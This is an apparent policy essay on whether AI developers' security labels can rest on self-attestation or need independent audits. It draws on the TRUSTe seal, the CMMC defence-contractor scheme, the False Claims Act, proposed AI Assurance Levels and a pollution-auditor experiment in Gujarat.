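With the lax audit, a buyer who trusts the label is right only slightly more than half the time. The careful audit does much better, at 86%, and that figure may be too low because it assumes that every non-compliant developer applies. If fear of embarrassment keeps all but 20% of them from applying, about one gets through, and the probability that a labelled developer complies rises to 97%.

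The last version, adverse selection, is worse than having no label at all. A weakly checked label tends to attract the firms that deserve it least, and compliant developers could plausibly pass it up even if it's free. Before anyone signs, a careful company's lawyers review the statement and ask for proof that every copy of the weights had two approvals, while a careless company signs right away. A developer with a strong reputation may also see little point in joining a list that includes its worst competitors.

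Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, derives the general condition from Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence:

P(complies | label) = P(label | complies) × P(complies) ÷ P(label)

In the first version, this is 1 × 0.4 ÷ 0.88, or 45%. The label raises the buyer's confidence only if P(label | complies) is greater than P(label), which is true if and only if compliant firms carry the label more often than non-compliant firms. In the first version, 100% of compliant firms and 80% of non-compliant firms carry it, so the label helps a little. In the last version, the rates are 50% and 80%, so a sensible buyer should prefer developers without the label.

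### The TRUSTe seal

Edelman, then at Harvard Business School, tested this condition on real websites. TRUSTe let websites display its privacy seal for a yearly fee and relied mainly on the sites' own assessments of their practices. Microsoft and eBay both displayed the seal.

To learn which sites deserved trust, Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software tested websites. The software entered a different email address in every sign-up form it found and counted the messages that followed. It also installed the sites' programs on separate virtual computers and scanned for spyware. Edelman compared the results for about half a million popular sites with TRUSTe's membership list.

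Of the 924 sites with the seal, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without it. In terms of Edelman's condition, about 0.17% of trustworthy sites carried the seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones. One member was Direct Revenue, an advertising company whose software reinstalled itself after users removed it, sometimes disguised as a printer driver.

Edelman also compared only sites that had forms or downloads, because sites with the seal might have been more complicated, with more forms and downloads that could fail a test. Sites with the seal still tended to be less trustworthy, though the link was weaker. The result also held after he adjusted for a site's popularity and type.

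A stronger objection is that SiteAdvisor and TRUSTe were measuring different things. TRUSTe's rules covered how a site disclosed and used personal information. They did not forbid spyware or limit how many emails a site could send, so a site could follow every rule and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. Edelman, who discloses a seat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, replies in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that most users would side with SiteAdvisor if the two disagreed. That is a fair point about users, since few had read the rules. But it means the study measures two problems together, weak checking and a scope that users misunderstood.

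TRUSTe (2006) disputed the study, calling its processes rigorous and saying that 12% of applicants failed on average and that every successful site had to change something first. Both claims can be true and the seal can still be misleading. In the first version of the example, 88 developers claim the label. If the scheme turned away 12% of them, all non-compliant, the chance that a labelled developer complies would rise only from 45% to 52%. The required changes are better evidence that certification has an effect, but a site could satisfy the requirement by rewording its privacy policy.

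TRUSTe seldom took action after a site had joined. It had revoked only two certifications in ten years, and it concluded that none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 required a member to change its practices.

The seal's members also seem to have got worse as their number grew. In January 1998 the seal had 28 members, none of which later failed SiteAdvisor's tests. By January 2006 it had 1,554, and 3.4% of them failed. (The 5.4% figure covers only members among the popular sites.) Edelman had no test results from the 1990s and had to assume that sites that behaved well in 2006 had always done so, so the trend is suggestive at best. The trend does fit a plausible explanation for why a poor seal can survive. The first members are respectable and give the seal a good name, users are slow to notice that later members are worse, and bad sites profit in the meantime.

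BBBOnLine, a rival seal program, checked its applicants more closely and required them to have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Only three of its 287 sites, or 1%, were untrustworthy. Edelman credits the stricter checks, but the sample is small. If these sites had been no better than average, about seven would be expected to be untrustworthy, and three or fewer would occur by chance about 7% of the time. Among sites with forms or downloads, those with the seal were estimated to be less trustworthy than those without it, but that difference could also be due to chance. BBBOnLine also had a backlog of applicants and later stopped accepting new ones.

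The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, took action over the reviews TRUSTe had promised. According to the FTC (2015), the company failed to carry out yearly recertifications more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013, and let people believe it was still a non-profit after it became a business. The final order forbids TRUSTe to misrepresent its certification process. *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (Los Angeles Times, 2014) reports that TRUSTe settled for $200,000 without admitting wrongdoing, and that its chief executive regretted falling short of the company's own standards.

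The payment was less than $200 for each missed review. TRUSTe charged its largest customers up to $7,999 a year, so a year's fees from 25 customers paying that rate would have covered it. Most of the missed reviews came after Edelman's data, so they can't explain the poor results in 2006, but they show how long a scheme can keep skipping checks it has publicly promised.

### Defence contractors who marked their own work

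The US Defense Department has relied on self-attestation on a much larger scale. Roughly 200,000 companies supply it, and many keep sensitive military information on their own computers. Since 2016, contractors that hold "controlled unclassified information", which is sensitive but not secret, have had to apply 110 security requirements from NIST. For years the department enforced this mainly through a contract clause.

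GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) describes what followed. In 2019 the department's inspector general found that contractors applied the requirements inconsistently. Congress told the department to create a common framework, and in 2020 the department set up the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, or CMMC, to verify compliance. Small businesses, which make up about three-quarters of the contractors, objected to its complexity and the cost of outside assessments. The department simplified the scheme in 2021 and completed the main rule in October 2024.

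CMMC has three levels. At Level 1, a contractor with basic contract information checks itself every year against 15 requirements. Level 2 covers the 110 requirements, and contractors with defence-related information need an outside assessment every three years. At Level 3, government assessors check 24 more requirements meant to stop advanced attackers. At all three levels, contractors must also affirm their compliance every year.

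While this scheme was being developed, auditors kept finding basic faults. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2022) reported that five of the contractors it examined had not restricted removable storage such as USB sticks, four had left unused accounts open, and one had no plan for responding to an attack. It blamed contracting officers for not verifying compliance.

Contractors' own figures also cast doubt on their claims. Contractors score themselves by starting at 110 and subtracting points for each requirement they don't meet, so a score can be negative. In an early survey by CyberSheath, a company that sells compliance services to contractors, 81% of respondents claimed to comply on the basis of self-assessment alone, but the average score was −15. Only 36% of respondents had submitted a score, so the two figures may cover somewhat different groups, but many of these companies evidently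 claimed to comply when, by their own scoring, they did not.

Scores have since risen, but contractors have become less confident in them. Poireault (2026), in *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate*, reports on CyberSheath's latest survey, for which a research firm questioned 302 contractors in May 2026. The average score rose from +33 to +51 in a year, while the share of contractors who were extremely or very confident that their score was accurate fell from 89% to 65%. Only 1% felt completely prepared for certification.

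The fall in confidence could mean that contractors had inflated their scores, or that they had started to look harder at their own evidence because outside assessments were due to begin in November 2026. If the second explanation is right, the prospect of an audit made contractors more honest before any assessor arrived. The survey results don't show which explanation is right.

In a separate survey, Kiteworks' *273 DIB Contractors Reveal CMMC 2.0 Readiness Gaps*, 96% of contractors were confident that their score would survive scrutiny, but only 29% had both a current score on file and a FedRAMP-authorised platform. Kiteworks sells compliance products, and its test is debatable, because a contractor that keeps sensitive files on its own servers may not need an authorised cloud platform. Kovacs (2026), in *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind*, describes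 the two surveys as consistent. In both, proof lags behind claims, but confidence was 31 points higher in the Kiteworks survey, perhaps because the surveys asked different questions.

Results from outside assessments are scarcer. ExecutiveGov cites an October 2025 survey in which 69% of contractors claimed compliance through self-assessment and 30% had undergone a validated outside check. In a 2026 survey reported by MeriTalk, 63% of contractors that had undergone an outside assessment said they passed at the first attempt. The other 37% presumably thought they were ready. Nearly all the assessed contractors had hired help to prepare, and they had sought assessment before most contracts required it, so the first-time failure rate among all contractors would probably be higher.

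None of these surveys compares a contractor's own score with the score an assessor later gave the same contractor. That comparison would directly measure how far self-attestation can be trusted. The department could make the comparison by requiring a new self-assessment just before each outside assessment.

### Why the Pentagon suspended the audits

CMMC's first phase, which relies on self-assessment, began on 10 November 2025. The second phase, due to start on 10 November 2026, would have generally required outside assessments at Level 2. The Department of War suspended it on 13 July 2026. The department's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) attributes the suspension to "prohibitive compliance costs and bureaucratic burdens" that were driving innovative companies out of defence work. Self-assessments remain in force, along with some assessments by government staff.

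The complaint about cost has merit. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), a law firm, cites a Small Business Administration estimate that outside certification could cost a small firm about $593,800. In 2021 the department estimated $4,042 to $117,768 per assessment, though the two agencies may have counted different things. But contractors were less troubled than these estimates suggest. In the CyberSheath survey, 53% called their compliance budget "just right" and 24% had more than enough, while 90% favoured a legal minimum standard.

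There were also too few assessors. *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements for Defense Contractors* (Poireault, 2026) reports that about 80,000 companies would have needed an outside assessment. *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) reports only around 100 assessors. Certificates last three years, so each assessor would have had to complete about 267 assessments a year, more than one every working day. Dave Schroeder, a security specialist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, suspected that the real reason for the suspension was that too few contractors would be ready in time.

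The department then asked industry for advice, including on whether self-assessments improve security in practice (Holland & Knight, 2026), a question it could have studied during the previous ten years. The Cyber AB, which accredits CMMC's assessors, answered that contractors had tried self-attestation and it had failed, and that nothing can replace outside verification. The Cyber AB would lose most of its purpose if the department disagreed, but the inspector general's findings support its answer.

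By September the department had more than 1,100 responses, and over half favoured the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, wanted a scheme that relied less on point-in-time assessments. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported on 27 October that the reform task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps. The requirement for outside assessment remained on hold. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* describes a survey in which most respondents already had Level 2 certification or were still working towards it, so some contractors evidently expect the requirement to return or consider the certificate worth having without it.

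Much of the argument for the suspension would not apply to large AI developers. A bill of $593,800 could ruin a machine shop with 20 employees, but it is trivial compared with a label worth $200 million. One hundred assessors, far too few for 80,000 contractors, would be plenty for six signatories. But AI developers could still persuade a government to postpone audits, and they have more influence than a machine shop.

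### Can the law make an unaudited label believable?

The best argument for self-attestation is that lying can be illegal. Under the US False Claims Act, a company that knowingly makes a false statement to get paid by the federal government can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. Kiteworks points out that the act still covers every attestation defence contractors have made, and Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026) warns that contractors still risk enforcement even though the audits are on hold.

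Triple damages help deter false labels, but they aren't enough on their own. If a court put the government's loss from Pellworth's false label at $200 million, Pellworth would owe $600 million. If the lie had brought in $200 million, Pellworth could still expect to profit from it as long as the chance of detection was below one in three. The loss is also hard to prove, since a government department that bought a working model may struggle to show how much poor protection of the weights reduced the model's value.

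The statement must also be specific enough that it could be false, so a government that relies on the law instead of auditors needs requirements as precise as an auditor would need.

Honest mistakes are another limit. The act covers reckless disregard for the truth as well as deliberate lies, but Pellworth's head of security sincerely believed that two people approved every copy. A court might consider it reckless to sign without opening the log, or it might consider it an ordinary oversight. A scheme could make a finding of recklessness more likely by requiring signers to list the records they checked.

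The False Claims Act protects only the government's money. A private hospital that relied on a false label would have to sue under its contract or hope that the FTC treated the claim as deceptive. The FTC can act against false seals, as it did against TRUSTe, but the prospect of a $200,000 settlement would not deter a company with $200 million at stake.

Edelman proposes extending liability to the organisation that grants the label. TRUSTe's terms told users not to rely on its certifications, and BBBOnLine disclaimed responsibility for its listings. If certifiers had to pay when they negligently endorsed bad companies, they would have a reason to check companies first. Their labels would then be audited, which may be the strongest argument for the proposal.

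### Who would find out?

Penalties matter only if somebody discovers the lie, and an employee is the most likely person to discover it. The False Claims Act lets private individuals sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered, usually between 15% and 30%.

Whether lying is worthwhile depends heavily on how many people know. Suppose that 20 engineers know that Pellworth has switched off its approval rule, and that each independently has a 3% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is about 46%, high enough to make lying unprofitable on average if the penalty is $600 million. If only five engineers know, the chance falls to 14%, and lying becomes profitable again. These figures are rough because real employees influence each other, but they suggest that whistleblowing works best against violations that many people can see.

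Employees also need to know what the company has promised. An engineer who has never read the attestation has no reason to think that a disabled approval rule violates it. A scheme could require each developer to show the signed attestation to all staff with access to the weights, and to protect those who report that it is false. No whistleblower could have exposed Pellworth's backup account, though, because nobody there had noticed it.

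The small number of leading AI developers offers another kind of protection, because journalists, researchers, competitors and officials watch the six companies that signed the White House accord far more closely than anyone watched 1,554 websites. These companies also have more to lose. A scandal over a false security claim could plausibly cut the value of a $400 billion developer by 1%, which is the $4 billion penalty in the first example. But if Pellworth is worth $1 billion, its owners can lose at most that much, so a lie that earns $200 million is profitable unless the chance of detection exceeds 20%.

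Reputation protects buyers best when the developer is large and outsiders can see its conduct. Customers may notice that a misuse filter has stopped working, and researchers can test the filter, but nobody outside the company can see who copied the weights. The leading developers' size makes them afraid of exposure, but it doesn't make outsiders any more likely to discover failures in the safeguards that buyers most need someone to check.

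A small group may also grow. TRUSTe's first 28 members seem to have deserved their seals, and later members benefited from the seal's good reputation. If the six signatories of the accord shared a label and it helped them win customers, dozens of less prominent developers would want to join. The newcomers would carry the same label, but the reasons for trusting the first six would not apply to them.

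### Self-attestation as a first step

An unaudited label might still be worth starting if audits followed. A scheme could require each developer to file its evidence with the signed statement. This would be better than a bare promise, because an assessor could later compare the statement with the evidence.

The prospect of a later audit can make a developer behave well before anyone has audited it. Suppose Pellworth signs in January and knows that an assessor will examine the year's logs in December, with a 90% chance of finding any violation. The penalty needed to deter a lie worth $200 million drops from $4 billion to about $222 million. Even if the scheme audits only one developer in four each year and finds 80% of violations, the chance of detection is 20%, and a penalty of just over $1 billion is enough.

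For this to work, Pellworth has to keep the logs in a form it can't secretly edit, and it has to believe that the audit will happen. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that the government will cancel the audit, the 90% becomes 45% and the necessary penalty doubles. Defence contractors who paid to prepare for November 2026 have seen that deadline withdrawn four months in advance, and they will probably worry less about the next one.

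The label should also show which stage it has reached. A public register could list Pellworth as "self-attested, no outside check" until an assessor had finished, so that a hospital would know it was relying on Pellworth's word. The entry could expire after 12 months if no audit had taken place, whatever the reason. Under CMMC, by contrast, contractors keep reporting their own scores for as long as the audits are on hold. With an expiry date, developers would lose their label if audits were delayed, so they would have a reason to want the assessors to arrive on time.

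## Who should audit, and who pays and checks the auditor?

Outside checks on AI developers have wide support. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, by Fathom, a group that promotes such checks, cites support from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and in a bipartisan draft bill. There is less agreement on who should do the checking. According to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), recent proposals include private certifiers, a single testing body, government approval before release, and outsiders who work inside the companies.

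### Five candidates

An auditor has to understand the technology, see the evidence, have no reason to please the developer, and have enough staff. Each of the five main candidates falls short on at least one of these requirements.

Government testing offices have good access, since developers already let the US and British offices test models before release. Developers have also fixed problems the testers found. No developer pays these offices, and they can draw on secret intelligence about attackers. But Brundage and colleagues expect most governments to struggle to hire and keep enough specialists, and they don't want one institution to hold all the power over AI. Britain's AI Security Institute has hired more than 100 technical staff on a budget of £66 million a year, but its US counterpart has a much smaller budget.

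Government offices also have to stay independent of politicians. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) warns that two Supreme Court decisions, *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter*, have weakened the independence and expertise of US agencies. US testers were reportedly asked to answer informally to a White House office, which suggests how this weakening could affect AI audits.

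Federally funded research centres, which work for an agency under a long-term agreement, are a step further from government. In its October paper on EO 14409, the Federation of American Scientists names four that could act as assessors: MITRE's security centre, a centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure buildings, experience with AI and cybersecurity, and defence contracts. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers for money. In *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, the Federation adds that such a centre can compete with industry for staff.

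These centres still depend on the government. A centre that told the NSA the agency's threshold was wrong would be criticising part of the Defense Department, which funds it. The October proposal also concerns model tests under EO 14409, so examining how Pellworth stores its weights would need a separate mandate, though the same staff could plausibly do both.

Accounting and security-assessment firms routinely do this kind of work for SOC 2 reports and, once accredited, for FedRAMP. They know how to sample logs and interview staff, and a firm with thousands of clients can lose one without much harm. Fewer understand how AI models behave. Brundage and colleagues find that ordinary security audits are mature but assessments of protections for model weights are much less developed.

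Specialist evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research know how to draw out a model's hidden abilities, but they are small. At the end of 2025, METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff, Apollo had 15 to 20, and the whole field probably employed only a few hundred people. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that many evaluators are small enough to become financially dependent on the companies they assess. Evaluators also need access to those companies' next models, and a harsh report can lead a company to refuse it, even if the evaluator takes no money.

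An industry self-regulator, such as the FINRA-style body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, could get money, experts and access from its members. But it would also be the least independent, because its members would be judging themselves.

| Candidate | Expertise | Access | Independence | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing offices | Strong on dangerous capabilities | Good, with secret intelligence | No developer money; exposed to politics | Over 100 technical staff in Britain, fewer in the US |
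| Federally funded research centres | Strong on cybersecurity; some AI work | Secure sites, but no mandate yet to audit safeguards | No developer money; dependent on government | Existing staff, with other work to do |
| Accounting and security firms | Strong on records and controls; weaker on models | Routine for company records | Many clients, but each client pays | Large |
| Specialist AI evaluators | Strong on model behaviour | Dependent on developers' goodwill | Often few sources of money | A few hundred people |
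| Industry self-regulator | Experts on loan from members | Easy to arrange | Weak | Unknown |

Since no candidate has everything needed, Brundage and colleagues propose a lead auditor who hires specialists and takes responsibility for the whole audit. At Pellworth, a security firm could lead the audit and test the storage log, and hire a specialist evaluator to test the model. Someone has to be responsible for the gaps between their work, or each may assume that the other checked the backup account.

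### How sure can an auditor be?

*Frontier AI Auditing* is the most detailed proposal for such audits. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, was OpenAI's policy chief and has founded a nonprofit that calls for independent audits, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). Several co-authors work for organisations that could carry out the audits, including METR, Apollo Research and the testing company UL Solutions. These co-authors know the work well, but their employers could gain from more auditing.

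The paper sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, which describe how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion. These levels are easy to confuse with RAND's security levels, which describe how strong an attacker a developer could stop. For example, an auditor could be very confident that Pellworth can stop only amateurs.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor could detect | What the auditor could miss | Rough cost |
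|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; use of several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious gaps in the company's documents | Differences between documents and practice; undisclosed models; deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; a partial view inside the models; samples of logs and decision records; interviews across the company | Negligence; selective reporting of test results; broken rules in the areas sampled | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
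| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to the models, including the weights; constant monitoring; authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Sabotaged monitoring tools; collusion among several parties; compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several separately chosen teams; surprise inspections; tamper-evident records; tests of the chips themselves | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

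At AAL-1, Pellworth would give the auditor its copying policy and a signed statement that staff follow it. She would take the statement largely on trust and miss the backup account. At AAL-2, if she chose copying as one of the areas to check, she would sample the storage log and probably find the unapproved copies. At AAL-3, she would see engineers switch off the approval rule at the second data centre as it happened, instead of discovering it on a later visit.

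AAL-4 is for companies that might falsify their own records. Brundage and colleagues compare it to checking compliance with an arms treaty, and think governments would probably have to take part. Even so, they stress that it is hard to know whether an auditor has seen everything, since somebody could carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick.

In January 2026 they considered only AAL-1 achievable immediately. They expected AAL-2 by the middle of the year if companies invested in it, and the other two levels, tentatively, in early and late 2027. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for every frontier developer and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. AAL-1 is too low for a label about weight theft, because it relies on the kind of statement that Pellworth's head of security made in good faith but got wrong.

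One weakness of the levels is that they combine how closely an auditor looks with how much of the company she looks at. Pellworth's assessor visited for only two weeks, as in an AAL-1 audit, but she checked the log herself, as an AAL-2 auditor would. Her finding about copies of the weights was solid, although she had learned little about the rest of the company. A label could report depth and scope separately.

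Brundage and colleagues prefer audits of the whole company, partly because a developer can protect the service its customers use while leaving its research computers exposed. Two frontier developers have had research secrets stolen. These risks are a reason for auditors to state the scope of an audit clearly and widen it over time, but a hospital can still use a narrow finding if it knows what the finding covers.

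There may not be enough auditors even for the lower levels. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers whose models could pose systemic risks are expected to give outside evaluators free access, according to Fortune. But the duty to use outside evaluators depends on whether a developer can find qualified ones, as Brundage and colleagues point out, so a shortage could give developers an excuse not to use them.

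### Who counts as qualified?

The White House accord calls for each company to have an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, but it doesn't define who is qualified or what independence means. Desai, whose firm Schellman sells such assessments, makes this criticism and could gain from rules that exclude less established competitors. The criticism is still correct, because two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality, and one of them could hire a firm that had helped design the controls it was judging. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of business ties before the work starts, and independent reviews of audit quality. Small developers should also be able to afford the process.

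Desai argues that neither AI testers nor professional auditors are automatically qualified to judge a whole system. One attempt to combine their skills is a joint offering from the AICPA, the US accountants' institute behind SOC 2, and AIUC, the company behind the AIUC-1 standard for AI agents. It pairs a SOC 2 examination of a company's controls with AIUC-1 certification, which includes new tests of the agent every quarter. A bank could learn from it whether the seller looks after customer data and whether the agent stays within its limits. As with AIUC-1 alone, the bank would not learn how well the underlying model's weights are protected unless the SOC 2 examination covered the computers that store them.

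BSI, Britain's national standards body, also sells certification. *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* (Singal, 2026) reports new schemes for high-risk biometric systems, language model performance, and how companies manage product risks. BSI was already accredited to assess some biometric systems under the EU's AI Act, such as software that identifies people at a distance or infers their emotions. Each of these assessments covers a defined kind of product or process. A scheme for protecting model weights would need the same kind of definition, and BSI has not announced such a scheme.

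In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology counted more than 524 companies in Britain that sold services or tools for checking AI, with about 12,500 employees in total, but could not tell how good their work was. It compared three ways to raise quality.

- **Certify the people.** An auditor would earn a professional qualification or join a register, as dentists and lawyers do. Customers could see that a firm employed competent staff, and newcomers would have a recognised career. But courses and exams would have to exist first, and nobody has settled which skills the job needs.
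- **Certify the process.** A firm could earn a quality mark for a particular method, such as testing a model for bias. Customers would get more consistent work. But certification is slow and expensive, as firms have found with Common Criteria, and a mark could suggest that experts agree on a method when they don't. It could also discourage firms from improving the method later.
- **Accredit the firms.** Britain's national accreditation body, UKAS, would check that a firm is competent, impartial and consistent. This is the strongest check on an organisation, but few standards exist for it to use, and the firms do such varied work that one set of requirements would hardly fit them all.

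Under the Starmer government, which ended in 2026, the department chose to start with the people and promised a group of experts to develop the profession, because it judged the market too young for the other two. UKAS has nevertheless been developing accreditation for firms that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI. Accountants could also use a general standard they already have. *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025), from ICAEW, an institute of chartered accountants, quotes the institute's head of technology policy as saying that this international standard, ISAE 3000, can apply to AI, though people disagree about whether it is enough.

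The department's reasons make sense for hundreds of firms whose work ranges from bias tests to risk reviews, but they are less persuasive for a label with a narrow purpose. If a scheme covered only how developers protect their weights, an accreditation body could write requirements for the five or ten firms involved. It could require, for example, experience with large data centres and the ability to search a complete storage log. Certifying individual auditors would also leave the most obvious conflict of interest in place, because a well-qualified auditor at the firm that offered Pellworth a three-day visit would still have an employer who wanted the contract.

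Qualified auditors can also do good work but examine the wrong things. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system could miss the most serious risks, ignore the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much. Audits could easily end up protecting companies more than the public if a government offered developers protection from lawsuits in return for being audited. Brundage and colleagues think that giving broad legal protection in exchange for a shallow audit would leave almost everyone worse off.

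### Who pays, and who checks?

Pellworth chose its assessor and paid her firm. Brundage and colleagues want payment to be the same whatever the auditor finds, but they recognise that this isn't enough, because the firm may still hope that Pellworth will hire it again next year. They also want to stop auditors from consulting for the companies they audit, require waiting periods before people move between developers and auditors, and ban lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit. Many AI experts hold such shares, so the proposal would let them help with narrow technical tasks if they disclose what they own.

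A common rule in other industries is that no client should provide more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's yearly fees. This limit is hard to meet in a market this small. A specialist firm that audited all six signatories of the accord, for equal fees and with no other work, would get about 17% of its income from each. If it audited only two, it would get half from each. A large accounting firm that charged $1 million for an audit could lose that client with little effect on its income. A strict limit would therefore favour the firms that know least about AI models, unless the accounting firms hired specialists or the specialist firms found other customers.

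Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to having developers pay for their own audits: insurers, regulators, or customers in high-risk industries could pay, or a levy on the industry could fund them. Insurers have a good reason to want accurate audits, because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But there is little evidence on how well these arrangements work, and Brundage and colleagues do not choose one, though they call for progress by the end of 2026.

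The Federation of American Scientists proposes a federal clearinghouse that would choose and pay auditors in place of the developers. Congress would set it up to accredit audit firms, collect fees from developers that opted in, and assign an auditor to each. The government would directly oversee the firms. If Pellworth joined, it would pay the clearinghouse and then learn which firm would audit it. The firm that offered a cheap three-day visit would gain nothing from the offer, because Pellworth could not accept it.

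The clearinghouse's opt-in fees are a weakness. If six developers of equal size funded it, any one of them could cut its budget by a sixth by leaving. That threat might matter most just after a critical audit. A levy required by law or fees paid several years in advance would be safer.

Accreditation checks auditors before they start work, but someone also has to check their finished audits. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" for this. It would be a nonprofit, so that it could pay more than the government does, but the government would approve its standards. It could fine audit firms, and it could ask a second auditor with the same access to repeat an audit as a test. Its board would include many people from outside the AI and audit industries, and several governments could appoint members so that no single government controlled it.

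Auditors need some protection too, because a developer whose share price fell after a critical report could sue them. A small audit firm might reasonably refuse to examine the riskiest models for fear of such a lawsuit. Brundage and colleagues favour legal protection for auditors who follow good practice, as long as someone remains liable when things go wrong.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

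The best evidence on how to pay and check auditors comes from factories in India. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator in the state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute have had to hire an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures their pollution and reports to the regulator.

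The original system had many of the safeguards that people now propose for AI. The regulator certified audit teams and renewed their certificates every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports risked losing their certification. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. Some auditors were evidently reporting measurements they hadn't taken.

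The researchers randomly put about half of 473 plants under new rules for two years. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to these back-checks, with the most accurate half getting 52,500 rupees and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

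Under the old rules, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. The new rules cut such false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more honestly under the new ones. This is strong evidence that accurate reporting depended on the rules as well as on the auditors' honesty and skill.

The plants also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how widely readings vary between plants. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by the researchers' own network, J-PAL, gives the reduction as 28%. Part of this reduction depends on a few very dirty plants under the old rules. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, it shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the plants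 that cleaned up were the worst polluters.

The plants that polluted most had the most to fear from an honest report. When the regulator found pollution at more than ten times the limit, over 70% of its actions were closure warnings or orders to cut off the plant's power, compared with under 10% when pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which one had the largest effect. Paying for accuracy may have helped, since reported pollution jumped when the bonuses began. The researchers argue that the changes depend on each other. For instance, if auditors had received higher fees without back-checks, they could have kept the extra money and continued inventing readings. They also warn that the benefits might fade after two years if back-checkers began to collude with auditors.

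Gujarat permanently adopted the main idea. According to J-PAL, software has randomly assigned auditors to plants across the state since 2015, and the plants pay a fixed price for the audits.

### Would this work with six clients?

Some parts of the Gujarat reform would be easier to apply to AI developers. Cost would be less of an obstacle for them than for a small textile plant, and a clearinghouse could afford to back-check every audit. It should do so, because if each of six audits a year had a 20% chance of being back-checked, none would be checked in about one year out of four.

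A better plan would be to repeat part of each audit. Suppose an assessor reports on 60 controls at Pellworth and invents five of the results to save time. If a second assessor repeats 12 of the 60 tests, chosen at random, there is about a 69% chance of repeating at least one whose result was invented. This works well for controls that leave records, because both assessors can search the same storage log for copies made without two approvals and should get the same answer.

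Back-checking works less well for tests of a model's behaviour. A back-checker in Gujarat could measure the same chemical at the same pipe as the original auditor. If one team finds a way past Pellworth's misuse filter and another doesn't, the second team may have been careless, or the first may have been lucky or unusually talented. Paying testers to agree could even make the search worse by giving them a reason to look only for weaknesses they expect others to find. Bonuses for accuracy should therefore apply to the records and not to the search for new attacks.

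Random assignment would also be weaker with so few auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year and 34 in the second. If only three firms were qualified to audit the six frontier developers, and each was randomly assigned two a year, Pellworth's auditor would have a one in three chance of getting Pellworth again the next year. Being lenient wouldn't win her business, since Pellworth wouldn't choose its auditor, but she would have reason to avoid a bitter dispute with a company she might soon audit again.

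An auditor might also want a job at a company she audits. With so few developers, an expert in AI security has few other places to work, and these companies can pay very well. A central pool does not address this problem. The waiting periods that Brundage and colleagues propose would help, though they admit that long ones could reduce the already small number of experts.

Changing auditors often creates a security risk that the plants in Gujarat didn't face to the same degree. Each new team learns how Pellworth guards its weights, and that knowledge would be valuable to a thief. A scheme could limit the risk by having auditors work at Pellworth's site on Pellworth's computers and by keeping each team for two or three years. Pellworth would still have no say in which team came, and a second team could repeat selected tests without seeing everything.

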